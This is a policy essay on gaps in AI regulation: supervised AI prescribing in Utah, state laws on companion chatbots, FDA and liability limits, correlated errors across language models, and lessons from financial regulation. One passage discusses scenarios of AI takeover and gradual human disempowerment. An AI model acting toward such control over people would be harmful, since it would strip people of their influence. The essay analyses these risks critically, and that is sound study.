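The state can loosen its supervision of the AI as the evidence improves. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. Doctors then review the AI's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on. If *n* cases contain no serious error, the true error rate is probably below about 3/*n*, so a clean record would suggest a rate below 3% after 100 patients and below 0.6% after 500.

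The legal terms are equally narrow. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some of the state's rules for 12 months, and only for the service Nolla described in its proposal. All other state and federal laws still apply, and anyone the AI physically harms keeps their legal remedies.

This is a good example of sectoral oversight, but it also involved an office that works across industries. The division that licenses Utah's health professionals signed the agreement together with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can negotiate such exemptions in any industry. The division contributed its knowledge of prescribing, while the AI office provided a legal route for an experiment that ordinary licensing law did not allow.

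The supervision works because a doctor can look at a patient's skin and judge whether the prescription fits. It would be less useful for detecting a gradual risk. Some topical acne treatments contain antibiotics, and if Nolla's list includes any, a doctor could correctly approve every prescription without considering their combined contribution to antibiotic resistance.

### AI companions

An *AI companion* is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, but people also use general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT. Companionship has no obvious sector regulator. It is not a treatment for disease, so the FDA has no clear role. State boards license therapists, but companionship requires no license. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on children. The order gave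 the FTC information about those companies, but not a continuing duty to track the harm.

Using AI for companionship is common. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of American adult internet users had significant emotional or social involvement with AI. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person.

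Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. Gallup's researchers stressed that this correlation cannot show that AI made them lonely. Lonely people may seek out AI, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both the loneliness and the chatting. These explanations call for different policies, because if AI companions comfort people who are already lonely, restricting the companions would make matters worse.

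An experiment can separate these explanations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than 30 popular assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, and the two-week group met more people in person. Working hours did not differ significantly between the groups. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey.

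The effect is small, and the participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. Mood and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly. But the result matters for regulation because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some reported asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI. If the finding holds up, part of the effect on loneliness comes from using AI for productivity, which a law about AI companions would not cover.

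Several states have nevertheless regulated companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required their operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California imposed similar duties in January 2026, added protections for children and let people injured by a violation sue. Its definition covers chatbots *capable* of meeting a user's social needs, with exceptions such as customer service bots. A developer therefore cannot escape the law by describing a chatbot as a general assistant.

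Illinois used occupational licensing to regulate AI therapy. In August 2025 it banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. This protects the meaning of "therapist", but a company that offers AI companionship and sympathetic conversation can probably stay outside the law.

The Petrie-Flom Center counts more than 200 AI statutes across 48 states, most of them narrow. It also notes that a December 2025 executive order authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The state laws on AI companions mostly address crises and deception. From July 2027, operators in California must report how often they refer users to crisis services, but no operator has to find out whether its users spend less time with their friends.

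### Judging products by their actual use

If claims are the problem, the FDA could pay less attention to them and more to how people use a product. The 2025 article *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* makes this case for mental health, arguing that chatbots with therapy-like functions should meet the standards for medical devices and citing documented harms, including suicides. The case is strong for ChatGPT Health, a separate product that OpenAI built around health questions and medical records.

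The FDA's authority is weaker over general chatbots. In 2021 the agency amended its regulation on intended use to clarify that an approved device does not gain a new intended use merely because its maker knows that doctors use it for something else. That protection does not cover an unapproved chatbot, but the agency would still have to show that the developer intended the medical use rather than just foresaw it.

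Any test of actual use also needs a threshold. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. A regulator could reasonably call that share incidental, but ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by mid-2025, so 1.9% is more than 300 million messages a week. The EPA faced the same choice between share and absolute amount when it called the 3% of world emissions from American power stations insignificant.

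If the FDA classified a general-purpose model as a medical device, the developer might have to consult the agency before making updates that also affect poetry and tax advice. Financial and legal regulators could require the same. The developer might prefer to block all medical questions, which would remove good advice along with bad. The FDA can regulate one function of a product and leave the others alone, but a company could then close its regulated health service while users kept asking the ordinary chatbot medical questions.

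Weissman and colleagues suggest a new kind of authorisation for general decision support, or one that assesses the company instead of each product. They admit that nobody knows how best to test the safety of software with such broad uses.

This approach hardly helps with companion chatbots. Friendship is not a medical purpose, so the FDA would have no power over such a chatbot even if it knew exactly how people used it.

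### Product liability

Product liability law lets people sue a manufacturer for injuries caused by a defective product, without waiting for a regulator to act. It generally covers foreseeable misuse, so a disclaimer protects the manufacturer less against these lawsuits than against FDA regulation.

Families have begun to bring product liability claims over chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this and similar cases, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations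 with ChatGPT, a general-purpose product.

Such cases can change what companies do. In November 2025, while the Setzer case was pending, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In medicine, people still disagree about who should bear responsibility. Health providers have urged the FDA to make developers responsible for generative AI devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

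Liability works best where a particular person suffers a serious injury and can trace it to a particular product. Someone who became 0.1 standard deviations lonelier could not prove it, let alone show that a chatbot was the cause, and few lawyers would take the case. Lawsuits therefore fail to address many of the gradual harms that sector regulators also miss.

### Which gaps are structural?

More money and staff would close some of these gaps, but others need new law.

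| Gap | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Health chatbots that disclaim diagnosis | Mostly remediable | The FDA can already treat design and known use as evidence of intent |
| General chatbots that answer medical questions | Probably structural | The maker's intent limits the FDA's power, though a court could interpret intent broadly |
| Wellness software | Some of each | Congress excluded software unrelated to disease; the FDA chose to leave other low-risk products alone |
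| Developers whose models run inside other firms' devices | Uncertain | The legal definition of a device includes components, but the FDA has proposed only voluntary filings |
| AI companions | Structural at federal level | The FTC can punish deception and unfairness, but no agency has a duty to control the harm; some states have filled part of the gap |
| Loneliness from everyday use of AI | Structural | Nobody has to measure it, and it falls within no regulator's remit |

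The second row is the least certain, because the FDA has not tried to regulate a general chatbot and let a court decide whether it can. The law may limit the agency less than its reluctance suggests. If the agency tried and won, that would show the gap had been remediable.

If the FDA lost, Congress could borrow California's method and define a device partly by what it can do. A model that could diagnose pneumonia would then be a device, whatever its maker claimed. Most leading general-purpose models would also qualify, so the FDA would have to review products whose other uses it lacks the expertise to judge.

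## Can harms that each regulator tolerates add up to one that nobody controls?

Everyday use of AI may make people lonelier, though only slightly for most, and no regulator has to measure this effect. Small harms like this can become a large one in three ways.

*Simple addition* requires no connection between sectors. If law firms, hospitals and schools each lose a little human skill because staff rely on AI, those losses add up across the country. *Interaction* means that a harm in one sector makes a harm in another worse. For example, AI-written phone scams do more damage in a town whose local news is full of unreliable AI articles, because people there struggle to find a warning they can trust. *Common-cause failure* occurs when many sectors depend on the same faulty component, much as banks got into trouble together in 2008 because they held similar mortgage investments.

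Somebody has to keep a running total of harms that simply add up across sectors, study the links between sectors that let harms interact, and oversee the component the sectors share to prevent common-cause failure.

### An illustration with twenty sectors

The earlier ten-sector example covered only simple addition. A version with twenty sectors can show all three mechanisms, again with invented numbers. Each sector suffers 0.4 units of some harm, each regulator acts at 1 unit, and society can bear 5 units in total. The total is:

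20 × 0.4 = 8

Society is well past its limit, although no regulator is even halfway to acting.

Now suppose that the harms interact. Twenty sectors form 190 pairs, and each pair adds 0.05 times the product of its two harms:

8 + 190 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 9.52

Interaction matters more as the harms grow. If every sector's harm doubles to 0.8, which is still below its regulator's threshold, the simple sum doubles to 16, but the extra harm from interaction quadruples, from 1.52 to 6.08.

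Interaction also gives each regulator too little reason to act. If one regulator cuts its sector's harm from 0.4 to 0.3, society's total harm falls by 0.138, because the other 19 sectors benefit too. A regulator that counts only the 0.1 reduction in its own sector misses more than a quarter of the benefit.

Common-cause failure works differently because it can leave the average amount of harm unchanged. Twenty sectors that each have an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year average the same number of failures as twenty sectors that all rely on one component with a 1% chance that year of failing and taking every sector down.

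| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in any one sector | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of ten or more failures in the same year | About 1.7 in a million billion | 1% |
| Chance of ten years without any failure | 13% | 90% |

A regulator that looks only at its own sector finds a 1% risk whether failures are independent or come from a shared component, so it cannot tell the two cases apart. The shared risk is also more likely to go unnoticed until it is too late. Independent failures usually happen one at a time, so other sectors can learn from the first, but a shared component will probably go a decade without failing in any sector.

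As with the two flight computers, even a small shared risk makes multiple failures much more likely. If only a tenth of each sector's risk comes from the shared component, the chance of ten or more failures is still about 0.1%, hundreds of billions of times higher than if the risks were independent.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. A shared fault can also do gradual harm that is harder to notice. If many employers use a model that slightly underrates older applicants, older people take longer to find work.

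### Why regulators may leave a problem to each other

Thresholds explain why no regulator has to act, but regulators often have some discretion to act sooner. In 2003, the law professor William Buzbee proposed the idea of a *regulatory commons* to explain why they may not use it. The name comes from the "tragedy of the commons", in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding another animal and bears only a small part of the damage. In a regulatory commons, many regulators each have partial power over a problem, and the result is neglect instead of overuse.

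According to Buzbee, a regulator that controls only part of a problem is unlikely to be blamed for leaving things as they are. It cannot control the other regulators, whose actions may make its own rules ineffective. Politicians also get little credit for tackling a problem they can only partly solve. With urban sprawl, for example, a town that restricts building may send developers to the next town.

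Suppose that five agencies share a problem and that acting burdens each of them with 3 units of expense and political trouble. If one acts alone, firms move most of the activity elsewhere and the agency prevents only 1 unit of harm. If all five act, they prevent 20 units of harm for a total burden of 15. Acting together is therefore worthwhile, but each agency would be unwise to go first unless it could count on the others. More money would help only if it paid for something that no agency has reason to do alone, so the failure is closer to structural than remediable.

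One objection is that agencies often compete for jurisdiction, and Buzbee reviews several theories that predict too much regulation rather than too little. Many come from public choice, a branch of economics that treats officials as pursuing their own interests. American states, for example, have passed laws on AI companions, but these mostly deal with suicide and deception, which attract attention, and don't address ordinary loneliness. Legislators may have chosen the problems that would win them credit, but a simpler explanation is that they had better evidence about the suicides.

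Research on American federal policy gives the theory limited support. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compared how thoroughly federal documents on AI cover each sector with experts' ratings of that sector's vulnerability. Some sectors received less attention than their ratings warranted. The study suggests that officials may have been trying to avoid regulatory overlaps, which is roughly what Buzbee would expect, or may have been cautious because they lacked technical expertise. It does not settle which explanation is right, and the difference matters because an agency could fix a lack of expertise by hiring engineers.

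### When the arithmetic misleads

The twenty-sector example assumes that AI does harm in every sector. AI may instead reduce harm in some, for example by catching tumours that radiologists miss. If it did 0.4 units of good in ten sectors and 0.4 units of harm in the other ten, the simple total would be zero. Interactions could also lower the total. If each pair of harms partly cancelled out instead of reinforcing each other, the total would be 6.48 instead of 9.52, which is still above the limit of 5. Even when the total is low, the result can be unfair, since the patients who benefit may not be the workers who lose their jobs.

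Adding harms together also requires a common unit, and regulators have no obvious way to add loneliness to lost privacy. Weighing one against the other would require a judgement about what matters in life, and people would reasonably disagree about it. This is a good argument against a single limit on "AI harm", but a weaker one against a separate limit for each harm, because loneliness in one sector can be compared with loneliness in another.

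Finally, some harms are already covered by a law that applies in every sector. If hiring software unfairly rejects women in twenty industries, the same ban on sex discrimination applies to American employers in all of them, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can investigate all but the smallest. The commission may still lack the staff to find the problem, but that could be fixed.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

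Economists and computer scientists call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many institutions rely on the same or similar algorithms. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised in 2021 the worry that if every institution uses the same model, their errors will be perfectly correlated. Having institutions use different models solves this only if those models make different mistakes.

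Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On a set of 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. On a second set, in which most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing.

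Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. This is awkward for regulators because firms have good reason to choose the most accurate models, and doing so may make their mistakes more alike.

Later studies had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Part of that shortfall may be due to weaker models outvoting better ones.

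Copies of a single model are more alike still. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies forecast the answers to 50 questions. A standard formula converts the correlation between forecasters' errors, ρ, into the number of independent forecasters that would be equally informative. Across four families of models, the average correlation between copies was 0.679, which gives:

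10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.679) ≈ 1.4

Ten firms that each buy advice from the same model may therefore have little more than one independent opinion between them.

The main objection is that two models can both get a question wrong because it is hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues used, adding an estimate of each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

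But Jo and colleagues also found a problem with that correction. They had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models barely seemed correlated, although they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation appeared as they added models from other companies. They concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the models had little in common or so much in common that the method could not detect it.

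In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether models that write alike also make the same mistakes. They measured how similar 38 models' writing was with ordinary file-compression software, since two texts with the same patterns take up less space when compressed together than two unrelated ones. They then looked at how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, using the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Choosing models that write differently may therefore reduce shared mistakes by up to half, but does not eliminate them. Choosing models whose answers differ in meaning made almost no difference.

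Why AI models make the same mistake matters less to a regulator than to a researcher. If a tax question is so hard that every model gets it wrong, accountants who rely on AI will all make the same mistake, whether or not the models share a flaw. But the remedy depends on the cause. Using a wider range of models helps if the models share a flaw, but if the question is simply hard, firms need better information or a human expert, who may get it wrong too.

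Correlated decisions can help some people as well as shut others out. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that used language models to rank real CVs. If 20 employers each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview at all. When each employer instead interviewed the quarter its model ranked highest, and the employers used a variety of models, about 20% got none, though some of those people may have been badly suited to the job. In a second simulation, each employer could hire only one person. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the employers used the same model than when they used different ones, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. But the employers were worse at hiring the best candidates.

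In these experiments, AI models made many of the same mistakes on tests, but hospitals, banks and schools would not necessarily all fail together, because they give models different tasks and instructions, and some have people check the results. The size of the risk also depends on how many of them buy from the same few developers, and a hospital regulator has little reason to find that out.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

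Employment may be a case where small harms simply add up. If an insurer, a software company and a call centre each hire two fewer graduates because AI can do the work, none of them has broken a rule or done anything unusual. But if employers across the economy do the same, young people could find it much harder to start a career.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence, using records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

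The 19% figure measures the employment gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. If each group of occupations employs 100 young workers and ten move from the exposed group to the other, employment becomes 90 in the first and 110 in the second. That is a gap of about 18%, although everyone still has a job. The harm depends on how many people switched to other work, how much they now earn, and how many found no work.

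It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. The study groups occupations by their exposure to AI, but it doesn't observe whether employers replaced people with it. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. The gap is therefore less likely to be a quirk of ADP's data. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and the sharp rise in interest rates that year probably also discouraged hiring in technology.

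European evidence is no clearer. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry, concludes that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on jobs. It reports an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, but notes that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons. In a survey of euro-area firms, Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more heavily tended to expect more employment growth. This is compatible with the American result, because a growing firm can hire experienced people and still take on fewer graduates.

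If AI is causing the gap, no sector regulator is responsible for addressing it. A banking regulator can stop a bank from taking reckless risks, but cannot tell it to hire more 23-year-olds. The US Federal Reserve has a legal duty to promote maximum employment, but total employment has not collapsed, and the Fed's main tool, the interest rate, affects the whole economy and cannot be aimed at young programmers.

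That does not mean a regulator should be responsible. Employers in a market economy are normally free to hire fewer people, and governments usually deal with the consequences through education, taxes and benefits. The case for intervening is stronger if firms are also failing to train the experienced workers they will need later. Each firm may sensibly hope to recruit people its competitors have trained, but this cannot work if every firm relies on it.

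### Does accumulated harm end in catastrophe?

Harms can accumulate without ending in catastrophe, because societies also repair damage. Suppose AI adds 1 unit of harm a year and people undo 20% of the existing harm each year. The harm levels off at 5 units, where the 20% that people undo equals the 1 unit that AI adds. If AI adds 2 units a year, the harm levels off at 10. But if people can never undo more than 0.9 units a year, the harm grows without limit. Forecasts of catastrophe therefore depend heavily on what happens to a society's ability to repair damage.

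Kasirzadeh argues that society's ability to absorb disruptions could gradually fail. In this "accumulative" scenario, many ordinary AI systems cause limited disruptions in different places. The disruptions spread through connected institutions and reinforce each other, and each one leaves society less able to absorb the next. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The usual picture of an AI catastrophe is instead "decisive", with a superintelligent system suddenly taking control.

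The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. AI-driven cyberattacks then shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people no longer believe official instructions. Governments struggling at home cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

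This scenario includes all three ways of building up harm, but also a huge coordinated attack. The attack causes the blackout, and the gradual harms explain why society fails to recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Connections do help a crisis spread, but they also help people send food, vaccines and engineers where they are needed. The scenario shows how a collapse could happen but includes no estimate of how likely it is.

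*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken people's influence over companies and governments without any attack or sudden shock. The paper points out that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have much less reason to care what people want.

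Competition would drive the change, because a firm or an army that insisted on human decisions would lose to one that did not. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens because they hardly need to tax them. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found any.

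Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution might not be able to correct another. Suppose that people lose their wages and the government supports them by taxing AI companies. This solves the immediate problem, but people now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying against the taxes. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss if people lose their influence, even if they remain comfortable. The paper also describes a worse outcome, in which people can no longer afford food or land.

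In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Jedlička doubts that people would put up with this. Jedlička argues that both papers treat technology as the main force in history and society as a largely passive victim. In their scenarios, each change reinforces the next and meets little resistance. In the past, people have organised against technologies that threatened their living. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Professionals who lose their jobs to AI may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

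Jedlička adds that countries will not all follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, for example, and the Chinese government controls more tightly how companies use AI. People may also respond to what they *expect* AI to do. The "social singularity" of the title is the point at which fear or hope about advanced AI changes society enough to redirect the technology, perhaps before it arrives.

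The criticism is partly right, since neither paper works out in detail when resistance would succeed, but it overstates how one-sided the two papers are. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and says that researchers do not yet know how to tell when stabilising forces will stop working. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance directly, arguing that people would not necessarily notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, partly because economic growth could hide their loss of influence. They also suggest that governments with AI-run police and armies could suppress a revolt.

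The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers made little lasting difference. Americans complained about coal smoke for about 90 years before Congress passed an effective law. Resistance can also make things worse if it turns into violent conflict. Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval, that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that societies' past luck with new technologies is no guarantee of future luck.

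The argument for regulating accumulated harm does not depend on whether that harm could lead to catastrophe. Coal smoke, for example, killed many thousands of Americans a year without threatening civilisation. But to know whether people were losing control, a regulator would need to measure more than harm. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from that of workers and investors, along with the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If both rose, people would probably be losing influence. To tell whether the loss was permanent, researchers would also have to study what happened when voters, workers or governments tried to regain it.

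## How have finance and environmental law handled harms that build up across many sources?

Financial and environmental regulators have spent decades trying to control combined harms that no single bank or factory causes. Financial regulators began working on the problem seriously after the 2008 crisis, when hundreds of banks that had met their regulators' requirements got into trouble at the same time. Environmental regulators have worked on it for longer, and for some rivers they have set a limit on total pollution and divided it among the polluters.

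### Why safe banks did not make a safe system

Before 2008, bank regulators mainly checked whether each bank had enough *capital*, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. They assumed that if each bank was safe, the whole system would be too. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (2009), a report by a group of economists, calls this assumption a "fallacy of composition".

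Suppose a bank owns bonds worth 100, has borrowed 95 to buy them, and must keep capital of at least 5% of its assets. If the bonds lose 1% of their value, its capital falls from 5 to 4, which supports only 80 of bonds. The bank therefore sells 19 of bonds and uses the proceeds to repay debt. If no other bank is selling, the price hardly moves and the bank is safe again.

Now suppose that every bank owns the same bonds and does the same thing, and that their sales lower the price by another 2%. Each bank loses 1.6 on the bonds it kept. Its capital falls to 2.4, which supports bonds worth only 48, so it has to sell about 30 more. An initial loss of 1% has led every bank to sell roughly half its bonds, even though they all followed the rules.

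Regulation can even cause banks to sell at the same time. The Warwick Commission, an inquiry set up by the University of Warwick, gave the example of a rule that makes firms hold much more capital against an asset once its credit rating drops below a certain grade. A single downgrade then gives every regulated firm a reason to sell.

More inspectors would not have solved this problem, because they would have found each bank behaving prudently. But *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* also describes a failure of will. Crashes usually follow booms, and supervisors already had plenty of discretion to restrain lending. They found it hard to use that discretion while lenders, borrowers and politicians were all enjoying the boom.

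The report distinguishes *microprudential* regulation, which oversees individual institutions, from *macroprudential* regulation, which oversees the financial system as a whole. It recommends both.

### AIG

The insurer American International Group (AIG) had $1 trillion in assets at the end of 2007. Regulators in more than 100 countries each supervised part of it, according to *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (Finn, 2010), testimony by an official of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OTS, a US agency, supervised the whole group, but only because AIG owned a savings bank with about a thousandth of the group's assets. The law required the OTS to protect that bank from the rest of AIG, but no agency had a duty to protect the wider economy from the group.

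An AIG subsidiary sold *credit default swaps*, contracts much like insurance in which the seller compensates the buyer if a borrower fails to repay a loan or bond. State insurance regulators had no power over these swaps because Congress had deregulated them, according to findings of the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported by Insurance Journal (2011). By the end of 2005, the subsidiary had sold $80 billion of swaps, mostly on securities backed by risky American mortgages.

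AIG's insurance companies were meanwhile lending out their securities and investing much of the cash they received in mortgage bonds. This programme grew to $90 billion, and the insurers' regulators had approved the agreements behind it. AIG was therefore exposed to the same housing market in two places, and insurance regulators had examined one but could not examine the other.

When house prices fell, both businesses had to hand over large amounts of cash. Credit rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, which increased the demands for cash, and the next day the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion.

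Some of this happened because the OTS was not diligent enough. It could examine the whole group and had reviewed the subsidiary several times. Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight* reports that the agency's acting director later admitted it had not fully assessed how vulnerable the swaps were. But even a more diligent OTS would have had no authority to regulate the swaps market and no duty to consider how AIG's collapse would affect other companies.

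The swaps' role in the wider crisis is disputed. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reports that Peter Wallison, a member of the Inquiry Commission, found no evidence that the swaps contributed significantly to the crisis and blamed government housing policy instead. Even if Wallison is right about the crisis, that would not excuse how the United States supervised AIG.

The gap also persisted after AIG's rescue. *AIG Remains in TARP Mini Book* (July 2012), a report by the inspector general for the bailout, noted that AIG's non-insurance business had gone more than two years without a consolidated banking regulator.

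### Who watches the whole financial system?

The United States, the European Union and Britain each responded to the financial crisis by creating a body to look for dangers across the financial system. All three bodies can issue warnings, but they differ in what they can do if a warning is ignored.

| Body | Power to warn | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), 2010 | Can recommend rules to a regulator, which must adopt them or explain why not | Can place a non-bank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision |
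| European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), 2010 | Can send warnings and recommendations to governments and regulators, which must act on recommendations or explain why not | None |
| Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), permanent since 2013 | Can make recommendations to anyone | Sets a capital requirement for all banks; can order two regulators to use certain tools, such as limits on mortgages |

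FSOC, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, brings together the heads of the US financial regulators. It can place a company under Federal Reserve supervision if two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, agree (Federal Register, 2026). It has done this to four companies, including AIG and the insurer MetLife. A court overturned the MetLife decision in 2016, partly because FSOC had not considered the costs, and FSOC had released the other three companies by 2018.

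The committee responsible for these designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required a meeting every quarter, according to the *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) by CIGFO, a council of inspectors general. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for designation. The auditors accepted that other committees were watching for threats and suggested changing the charter.

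In March 2026 FSOC proposed that it first try to regulate a risky activity wherever it occurs, and designate a company only if that fails and the benefits justify the costs. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the cost-benefit test is consistent with the MetLife ruling. Starting with activities makes sense, because strict rules for one company may simply send its business to a competitor. But the proposal raises the level of damage that counts as a threat, and treats burdensome regulation as a possible risk to stability. FSOC was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury.

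FSOC's recommendations have had some effect. In 2012 it proposed changes to money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts, after the Securities and Exchange Commission failed to agree on any. The commission adopted its own reforms in 2014. These reforms were not enough, and the Federal Reserve had to support the funds in March 2020, as it had in 2008.

The ESRB's warnings have a similar record. In 2016 it warned eight countries about household debt and house prices. Three years later it sent formal recommendations to six of them because the danger remained.

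Of the three, the FPC has the strongest powers, and one of its measures closely resembles a limit on a total. Since 2014 it has recommended that no more than 15% of new mortgages exceed 4.5 times the borrower's income. Regulators at first applied this limit to each large lender separately. In July 2025 the FPC recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15% as long as the market as a whole did not.

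Even so, it failed to prevent a spiral of forced sales in September 2022. British pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to government bonds. When bond prices fell, the funds had to sell bonds, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. The FPC had drawn attention to this kind of borrowing in 2018, but other regulators supervised the pension schemes, and many of the investment funds they used were based in Ireland or Luxembourg.

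### Making banks save in good times

The *countercyclical capital buffer* is an extra capital requirement that regulators raise during a boom. A 2% buffer requires a bank with £100 billion of risk-adjusted assets to hold another £2 billion of capital. In a crisis, regulators can cut the buffer to zero so that banks can absorb losses without having to sell assets or refuse loans to meet the requirement.

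*The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* proposed a version of this in 2009 that would tighten automatically as lending grew faster than the economy could sustain. The international standard that regulators adopted the following year uses a similar measure as a guide. It compares total private debt, as a percentage of GDP, with its long-run trend. If debt is *g* percentage points above trend, and *g* is between 2 and 10, the suggested buffer is:

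2.5% × (*g* − 2) ÷ 8

The suggested buffer is zero for gaps below 2 points, 1.25% for a gap of 6 points, and capped at 2.5% for gaps above 10 points.

The formula does not bind regulators, unlike the rule the economists wanted, and regulators have had good reasons to depart from it. In Britain, the borrowing boom before 2008 raised the long-run trend so much that later debt looked low in comparison. The FPC therefore also relies on other evidence, and has kept the buffer at 2% since July 2023. The US Federal Reserve can also set a buffer, but has never raised it above zero.

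The best evidence that such buffers help comes from Spain, which from 2000 required its banks to set aside extra reserves in good years. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues found that, after the crisis began, firms that borrowed from banks with larger reserves got more credit, kept more of their workers and were more likely to survive. But the reserves were far too small to cover the losses from the collapse of Spain's property market, and the government needed a European loan in 2012 to rescue its banks.

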